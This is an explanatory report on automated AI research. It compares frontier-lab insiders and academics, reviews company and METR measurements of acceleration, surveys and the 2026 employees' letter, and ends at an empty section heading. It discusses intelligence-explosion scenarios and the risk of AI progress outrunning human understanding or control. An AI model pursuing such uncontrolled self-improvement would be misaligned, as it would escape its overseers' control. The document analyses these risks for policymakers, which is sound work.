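# Lab Insiders and Academics in Policy on AI Research Automation

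## What is AI research automation, and who are the insiders and the academics?

AI research automation, often called "automated AI R&D", is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. It ranges from a model that helps a programmer find a bug to a hypothetical laboratory that runs without people. Most of this work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments are deciding how to respond, and much of the expert opinion available to them comes from insiders, who work at those companies, and academics, who work or study at universities. The two groups tend to see the matter differently.

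*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research between the two jobs that drive it at most frontier labs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The report came out of a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, when AI helped mostly with the engineering. One lab employee at the workshop said he had used internal tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

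### Automation, self-improvement and explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster or better. People use the phrase in two ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post of November 2026, defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involved. AI is already accelerating AI development, but nobody has yet built a system that can develop its successor alone. A minister who hears experts disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be hearing them use different definitions.

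An intelligence explosion is a further step, in which AI speeds up AI progress so sharply that years of it happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about one in the 1960s, and whether it will happen is still uncertain. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call on governments to prepare urgently. They write that productivity gains so far are too small to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close. Scarce computing power, diminishing returns or tasks that are hard to automate could all limit the acceleration.

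Anthropic has sketched three futures, summarised by The Decoder: the trend stalls, efficiency keeps rising while people set the direction, or AI systems take over the whole process of improving themselves. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely and places itself on the second path. All three start from the same present, in which AI does a large and growing part of the work. On their own, figures showing that automation is under way are therefore weak evidence of which future comes next.

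### How far automation has gone

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reported for Reuters that the company's model, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work as of August, up from 1% in March.

"Leads" is the name for AL4, a level on a scale of AI automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explained that Anthropic borrowed the scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic classified its own work using Slack messages and other internal records. More than 90% was at AL3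 or above, and nothing it measured had reached AL5.

The figure measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how fast the work goes or how much the AI-led part contributed to the next model. Suppose the shares stand for working time, and Claude had done its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI helps with most of the rest too, or smaller, if people spend the time they save on checking its output. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also concedes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

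OpenAI instead estimates how often its coding agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI calls the result a partial picture and says people remain central. Google, in a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, gives no number and says only that AI has some part in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. The three companies' reports are too different to show which has automated most.

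Policymakers usually want to know how much AI speeds up research. For Anthropic in 2026, there are at least three answers, and they differ by as much as a factor of six. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, and calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good, line for line, as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with that calculation.

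Those colleagues work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models and that gave the third answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about eleven weeks its researchers spent with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they did not rule out 1.3 times or 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with wide uncertainty. They gave the Slack polls very little weight, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the company by the same amount.

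The twofold estimate is preferable because the people who made it had seen both the polls and the underlying data. But company figures don't always run high. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was poor evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR later compared the company's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders therefore can't correct company figures by applying a standard discount.

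### Why outsiders see so little

Frontier labs use new models in their own work before selling them, and may never sell some of them. This practice is called internal deployment. The Indian Express reported that the models behind the acceleration METR measured were unreleased, and that three of them had finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier company document had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 times from the same kind of benchmark index once it included unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. An academic could reason correctly from all the available data and still be wrong about what was happening inside the labs.

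Better public tests would be of limited help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that benchmarks show what a model can do, but that measuring how much it speeds up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies. This argument makes the companies indispensable, but it is also correct, because outsiders can see little of how a lab divides work between people and machines.

Most of the information that becomes public is what companies choose to release. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues called this information "patchy, voluntary releases". Disclosure has grown a lot since then, and OpenAI now says the law should require labs to report indicators of AI research automation. But Chan and colleagues still found coverage uneven in September. They found that existing reporting rules either omit internal research uses or don't specify what companies must report.

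METR's assessment was the deepest outside review, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from it and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company removed these details because they were commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason may well be a good one, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing what was removed.

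### Who the participants are

"Insiders" and "academics" are convenient labels for people in rather different situations.

Some insiders speak for their company. When OpenAI publishes success rates or a chief executive calls for regulation, the statement comes from a company with its own data and interests. Other insiders speak for themselves. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed seven current lab researchers who were promised anonymity, which lets people disagree with their employer's position but also stops readers from checking who they are. McCandlish's post falls somewhere in between. He wrote under his own name that he thought the redactions were the right call, then described what "we" would publish in the coming weeks, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

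Former insiders can speak more freely than current ones. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post. But former insiders' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who left Anthropic in March last saw the company when Claude led 1% of the work.

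Academics differ in seniority and in whether they have company ties. Of the nine that Field and colleagues interviewed, three were professors, one was a postdoctoral fellow and five were PhD students. Academics with no company money or second post are the most clearly independent, but they usually have the least access. Others hold positions in both academia and industry. The economist Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic on the paper by Chan and colleagues, which he wrote with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and professors from Oxford, Berkeley and Toronto, among others. Academic institutions can have company ties too. Quartz noted that Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field that policymakers often cite, has Google and OpenAI among its supporters and company staff among its writers. These ties don't make the work wrong, but they do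 mean that a university's name on a report doesn't prove it is independent of the industry.

Independent evaluators such as METR are neither lab insiders nor academics. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. It discloses partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and tokens (credits for running their models). Such an evaluator sees more than almost any professor, but only while companies keep granting it access.

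### Evidence, advice and decisions

Policymakers can ask any of these people to share what they know, make recommendations, or take part in the decision. The case for including someone depends on which of these they are asked to do.

Insiders have their strongest claim as sources of evidence, because access matters most there. An employee with a large stake in the answer may still be the only person who knows how many agents were running last month, and an official can guard against bias by sending someone to check the records. Academics bring a different kind of evidence, such as how much more research effort fields like agriculture and drug development have needed to maintain the same rate of progress.

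Advice mixes facts with aims, and a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias an adviser's judgement, is harder to check for in a recommendation than in a number. Inside access also doesn't settle what to recommend. If it did, the heads of three companies that train large models should have agreed more than they did in September 2026. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for government regulation to support a slowdown, OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators.

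Making decisions requires a mandate, which neither a job at a lab nor a professorship confers. President Trump rejected the idea of new rules that same month, and whatever the merits, he did so as a public official. But where the state makes no rule, labs decide when to use a new model in their own research, and Anthropic chose which parts of METR's findings the public could read. Some insiders therefore already hold the third role, making decisions, by default.

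Based on their interviews, Field and colleagues recommended in one sentence that policy discussions include both frontier-lab researchers and academics. They did not specify whether either group should testify, advise or vote.

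## How far apart are the views of the two groups?

Field and colleagues recommended hearing both groups because their interviews found what they call an "epistemic divide". Most of the insiders interviewed saw a clear route to AI that automates AI research. The academics were more doubtful, especially about explosive growth. No other study compares the two groups so directly, but this one included only seven insiders and nine academics. Larger surveys suggest a smaller gap or none, but they rarely separate frontier-lab employees from the rest of the industry.

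### How the interviews worked

The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Besides the seven insiders and nine academics, they spoke to four former insiders, three people from other companies and two from nonprofits. They counted only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as frontier labs.

The team recruited participants in three ways. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement". Eight had taken part in relevant workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The other ten came through personal contacts, including earlier participants, whom the team asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Many of the contacts came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study.

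This recruitment could have biased the comparison in either direction. Academics who publish on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than the average professor, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Insiders found through contacts from a safety programme may worry more than their colleagues, which would make the gap look larger. It's hard to say which effect was stronger, and 157 of the 182 invitations produced no interview.

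The first author alone drew up the categories for analysing the transcripts. For the charts that compare groups, the team had Anthropic's Claude assign each speaker a position based on the transcript, with "unsure" as an option. They did not measure whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

### Where insiders and academics differed

The two groups differed most clearly on the path to automation. Insiders mostly thought steady improvement of existing methods would be enough. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Former insiders had mixed views. Participants from nonprofits and other companies also mostly saw major obstacles, so doubt was not limited to universities.

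Individuals often didn't share the typical views of their group. One professor described automating a PhD student's work as a huge search through possible training choices, and saw no obstacle to it. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within a year or two.

Scepticism about an intelligence explosion was also common outside academia. Field and colleagues found technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 transcripts. Only nine of the transcripts came from academics and five from people at nonprofits and other companies, so at least two of the 16 came from current or former insiders. One insider saw self-improvement as a gradual change that had already begun, and so objected to treating it as something that somebody will one day switch on.

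A group of mostly academics had little concern about the risks of automated AI research, though they did not rule out that it could happen. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Participants also disagreed on other questions, but split less neatly by employer. One was whether labs would release models that can do AI research or keep them for internal deployment. Of the 20 participants who took a clear position, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. Those who expected labs to keep the models internal cited competitive advantage and scarce computing power. Others said that labs need revenue to satisfy investors, and one insider thought that "the FBI would raid them" if they held such a model back. Field and colleagues don't contrast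 insiders with academics on this question.

They also asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments once AI crosses them. Participants split over whether these would work. One common objection was that a threshold precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, ends up measuring something other than the danger it stands for. Another was that nobody could verify compliance. A former insider worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. All the objections that the paper attributes to a particular person come from current insiders, former insiders or nonprofit staff. Doubts about red lines were therefore clearly not limited to academics, though academics may also have had them.

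### What they shared

Seventeen of the 25 described much the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over pieces of research under human direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Optimists and sceptics both made this distinction, but they differed over how much of an obstacle the ideas would be.

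Concern about side effects was also widespread. In 18 transcripts, the speaker said automated AI research would make other AI risks worse, and in 17, the speaker feared that regulators and institutions would fall behind. Power concentration came up in only six, although Field and colleagues list it in their abstract among the most frequent concerns.

Several other figures in the abstract are hard to reconcile with the results. The most quotable is that 20 of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but no count in the results matches this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that 14 of the 25 ranked it as a serious or primary risk, based on a count from the chart of risk rankings.

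| Claim | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research is among the gravest AI risks | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 rank it serious or primary, by the count of Bodkin and colleagues |
| Labs will increasingly keep their best research models internal | 17 of 25 | 10 of the 20 with a clear position |
| Transparency measures are a good idea | "almost all" | 5 clearly preferred them to red lines |

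Some of these mismatches may come from different wording. For example, a person can favour transparency without preferring it to red lines. But 80% sounds much closer to a consensus than 56% (14 of 25), so a policymaker citing the study on risk should use the lower figure until someone publishes the coding behind the higher one.

### What so small a sample can show

Suppose, hypothetically, that six of the seven insiders (86%) and three of the nine academics (33%) saw a clear path to automation. Fisher's exact test, a standard tool for small samples, gives the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this unlikely if the two groups did not really differ. Even for this large gap, the p-value is about 0.06, just above the 0.05 cutoff that researchers conventionally use.

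If the seventh insider had agreed with the other six, the p-value would drop to about 0.01. Claude's reading of a single transcript could therefore determine whether such a gap counted as statistically significant. The test also can't correct for how participants were recruited. Even unanimous agreement among insiders recommended by each other's friends would be weak evidence about the views of thousands of lab employees.

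The interviews are better evidence of what people think and why than of how many think it. They show that some insiders have doubts and some professors have none, and they record the arguments on each side in some detail. They also improve on two earlier interview studies, which dealt mainly with bottlenecks and timelines and could not have supported a comparison between groups. Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI in 2024, and Leibowich and colleagues later interviewed five.

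### Differences between countries

Some of the apparent gap between labs and universities may be a gap between Silicon Valley and other places. All the insiders worked for American-owned companies, while the academics included a professor at a Chinese university and others with European experience.

The professor said that people in China who discussed an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a social network, thought it was impossible or years away. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. Participants familiar with Germany and the United Kingdom described similar scepticism there, and one PhD student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative, and the accounts are more than a year old. But if a European government consulted its own professors and American lab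 staff, it could easily mistake a difference between countries for a difference between professions.

### Larger panels find less disagreement

The best-known larger sample is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its members make monthly forecasts about AI. At launch, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 1,400 members of the public.

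After three rounds, the institute compared every pair of expert groups on every question where a forecast clearly implied faster or slower AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The institute concluded that the groups largely predicted similar futures, and that this cast doubt on the popular belief that AI company employees expect faster progress than others do.

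That conclusion is sound for the groups the institute compared, but those groups don't correspond to lab insiders and academics. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, which included the chipmaker Nvidia. Of the 76 computer scientists, only 41 were professors, and some of the others worked at research institutions outside academia.

Such mixing can hide a large gap. If the 20 people at leading companies gave an event a 60% chance, while the other 56 industry members agreed with academics that it was 20%, the industry average would be about 31%. A 40-point difference between insiders and academics would then appear as an 11-point difference between industry and academia, which individual disagreement could easily obscure. So although LEAP is good evidence against a wide split between professions, it is weak evidence about frontier labs.

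*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covered 69 economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts between October 2025 and February 2026. It has a similar limitation, because its academics are experts on the economy rather than on AI research, and it groups industry staff with policy specialists.

Individual experts in LEAP do disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, experts forecast what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. The most optimistic quarter said at least half, and the most pessimistic quarter said 10% or less. Knowing that an expert is a computer scientist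 or works in industry helps very little in predicting where they fall in that range.

### Chief executives are a special case

The views of frontier lab heads do differ greatly from the panel's. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, might be five to ten years away.

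In April and May 2026, panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AGI was defined strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A stricter definition pushes the date back, but probably can't explain the whole difference of 15 years or more.

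These comparisons cover a few chief executives, who also have investors to persuade, so we can't infer from them what the median research engineer at the same company expects. Even Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts were years apart.

Computer scientists and industry experts could agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. In late 2025, LEAP members forecast the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was five problems out of 15, so the score is noisy.

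### Published researchers in 2026

In a newer survey, the online publication Cybernews asked directly about self-improvement. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, it questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 26% thought that recursively self-improving AI already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. About 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 3% thought it would never happen.

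Even a random sample of 103 respondents would have a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points around the 26%. Some of the disagreement may also come from the two meanings of recursive self-improvement, which Cybernews described both as AI helping to create a better version of itself and as a process with little human involvement.

About 30% of the same researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping it.

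Support for a slowdown suggests that the research community outside the labs is not relaxed about AI. But researchers can want a slower pace for many reasons, even if they doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming. Most respondents thought the greatest dangers came from how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society.

Cybernews defined its sample by publications. Company scientists also publish, and the reported results do not separate them from university researchers. There seems to be no 2026 survey that asks many frontier-lab staff and many academics about AI research automation, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

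### The employees' letter

Insiders made one large public statement in 2026, an open letter to the US government called "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of frontier AI companies published on July 28. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that progress will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

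Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By August 2, the list had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026).

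The signatories are numerous but make up a small share of each company's staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. He found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The employee counts are rough and cover all staff, not only researchers. The signatories also include non-researchers, such as a recruiter and an account executive.

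Because people chose whether to sign, the letter shows little about numbers beyond a minimum level of support. More than a thousand employees supported the request, including people who run research at several competing labs, so worry about automated AI research is not confined to academics or campaigners. The letter doesn't show what the other 96% think. Some presumably disagreed, others may never have seen it, and others may have feared for their jobs. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names.

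Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, but this difference is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Anthropic's staff may have been more worried, or they may have signed because their chief executive had, which makes signing easier and perhaps adds a little pressure to sign. The signatures also can't measure a gap between the two groups, because there was no equivalent letter for academics.

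### How much insiders disagree with each other

Nearly all of the 70 signatories who left comments on the first day wanted the option of slowing down, but they disagreed about whether anyone should use it. Their comments suggest a narrower agreement than the "chilling consensus" among the people who build AI that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described.

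Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal".

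They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry steers policy towards its own interests.

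Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, wrote that AI had significantly increased the company's rate of progress, but that he was not sure "if or where it tops out". Few people are in a better position to know, and this is the question that sceptical academics press hardest.

Like Korinek, some signatories belong to both groups. Dawn Song signed as a vice-president at Meta but is listed as a Berkeley professor on the paper by Chan and colleagues. Anyone surveying the two groups would have to put her in one or the other.

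### Has the gap narrowed since 2025?

Expectations outside the labs have risen slightly. LEAP asked members in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

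AI models improved faster than the experts forecast. In the same survey, members predicted the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

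A rise in outsiders' expectations narrows the gap only if insiders' expectations rise less, and insiders' expectations may well have risen more. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the letter, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, even though she kept updating her predictions. The LEAP averages also combine the answers of the few insiders on the panel with everyone else's. The joint paper by Chan and colleagues shows that some academics and insiders can now agree on a long text about intelligence explosions, but they chose to work together, so their agreement may not be typical of the two groups.

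The subject of the disagreement has probably changed more than its size. In 2025, participants could still argue about whether AI would do much of the work of AI research. One professor told Field and colleagues that 10,000 lines of correct code from a model would be a milestone. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so the case that AI can't do the engineering is now much weaker.

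Doubts about whether current methods are enough have lasted better than other doubts. In October 2026, 52% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were confident that current methods would be enough. This resembles the view of several academics in 2025, who thought that automating AI research would require ideas nobody had had yet, though the comparison is loose because Cybernews asked about AGI rather than about automating AI research.

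## Why do they disagree?

Interviewees in the study by Field and colleagues gave four explanations for why lab insiders and academics disagree. Insiders may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. People who already expect rapid progress may choose to work at labs. Insiders may gain from optimism about their own product. And academic culture may reward scepticism and punish speculation. Which explanation is right matters for policy, because only some imply that the two groups would come to agree if labs shared more of what they know.

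| Explanation | What it predicts | Would sharing information narrow the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Outsiders who get inside access move towards insiders' views | Yes |
| Selection | New recruits are as optimistic in their first week as long-serving colleagues | Barely, because the two groups disagreed before seeing any inside data |
| Incentives | Optimism rises when a company is selling or raising money | Partly, because outsiders could check claims about the present but not forecasts |
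| Academic culture | Academics take explosion scenarios more seriously in private than in public | Partly, because public data would make the subject more respectable |

### Private evidence

A former insider told Field and colleagues that people inside labs remember how much weaker AI was two and four years earlier. They also remember the arguments people made at the time against further progress, which "just turned out to be false".

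The best test so far of the private-evidence explanation is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which gave outsiders access to inside data. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The assessment's central estimate was about twofold. The explanation predicts this kind of result, but METR's staff already took automated AI research seriously enough to spend months investigating it, and a sceptical professor might have read the same records differently.

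Academics can also learn less from published research than they used to. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reported Hassabis's view that commercial pressure now stops companies from sharing some of their work as openly as before.

But people with inside access give different explanations for recent progress. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said self-improvement was behind the recent leap in its models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). That same month, OpenAI reported that its base models had improved steeply in 2026, which it attributed mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). The two companies may be in different situations, but a government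 that consulted only one of them could misjudge how much automation matters across the industry.

### Selection

Lab participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs. This is plausible, since researchers who expect AI to transform the world soon have an unusually strong reason to work at the labs building it. Surveying the same researchers before and after they join a lab would test this directly, but nobody seems to have done so.

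Selection is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. One insider said that labs also employ people who don't believe in artificial general intelligence, and that even they discuss these scenarios at work, with encouragement from leadership. All the insiders interviewed reported regular discussions of this kind. Working at a lab may therefore turn some doubters into believers, through good evidence or social pressure. Stephanie Chan, the Google signatory who said the speed of progress kept surprising her, seems to have changed her expectations on the job.

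### Incentives

The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs answer to investors rather than peer reviewers, and so have a reason to exaggerate. Some public statements fit this explanation. Google DeepMind's Jasjeet Sekhon has linked the industry's huge capital spending to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, which TNW called "a research hope with real doubts attached". At Google's 2026 developer conference, Hassabis ended more than two hours of product announcements by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". According to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, the ending was deliberate, and Hassabis said he wanted to be authentic about what he thought, though a sincere forecast can also be good marketing.

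Insiders also say things that don't obviously help sales. In January 2026, Hassabis told Albergotti that shortages of parts such as memory chips were limiting how fast the industry could move, and that this might be a good thing. In November, OpenAI published measurements that labs usually guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

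The insiders in the interview study were anonymous and had little to gain from impressing the interviewer, yet most of them saw a clear path to automation. Anonymity doesn't remove every bias, because people like to believe that their work matters, especially if their pay includes company shares. But the insiders' answers suggest that salesmanship explains companies' public statements better than it explains what their researchers think.

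### Academic culture

One professor told Field and colleagues that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who raised intelligence explosion scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab insider thought academics also feared losing funding.

Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all. People who have never considered an argument haven't rejected it, so a survey that requires them to choose an answer may record inattention as disagreement.

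The academics in the study were also anonymous but still more doubtful than the insiders, so fear of ridicule can't fully explain the disagreement. The subject has also become more respectable. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026, and several prominent professors put their names to the paper by Chan and colleagues. If stigma were the main cause, academic scepticism should have fallen since 2025, but there is no repeated survey of academics to show whether it has.

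Academics also have good reason to be habitually skeptical, because AI researchers spent decades making promises they didn't keep. But the cause of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, so an insider who owns shares can still be right about automation, and a professor who fears ridicule can still be right about bottlenecks. Judging who is right means looking at their arguments.

### The CSET workshop

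The July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought insiders and academics together with people from government and civil society. For a day and a half, AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters discussed where automation might lead, what signs would show which path it was taking, and what governments might do.

Participants with strong views tended to fall into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues describe these camps by what people expected, not by where they worked. They found that participants easily "talk past each other" because they had different mental models of automation, and set out four:

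- In the explosion model, AI automates a growing share of AI research. It might raise productivity by 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, because faster progress also removes the remaining bottlenecks.
- In the fizzle model, AI also automates a growing share, but the resulting discoveries are too small to keep the loop going, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- In the Amdahl's law model, AI automates some activities, such as writing code, but not others, such as devising whole research programmes. The activities left to people set the overall pace.
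- In the expanding pie model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of human work. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

In all four models, AI does more of the work than it does today, so two people can accept the same figure for what share of the code AI writes and still disagree about what will happen next.

The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. Besides the two described earlier, METR (2026) found a third in a note on the economics of the subject, where the term means feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

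### Amdahl's law

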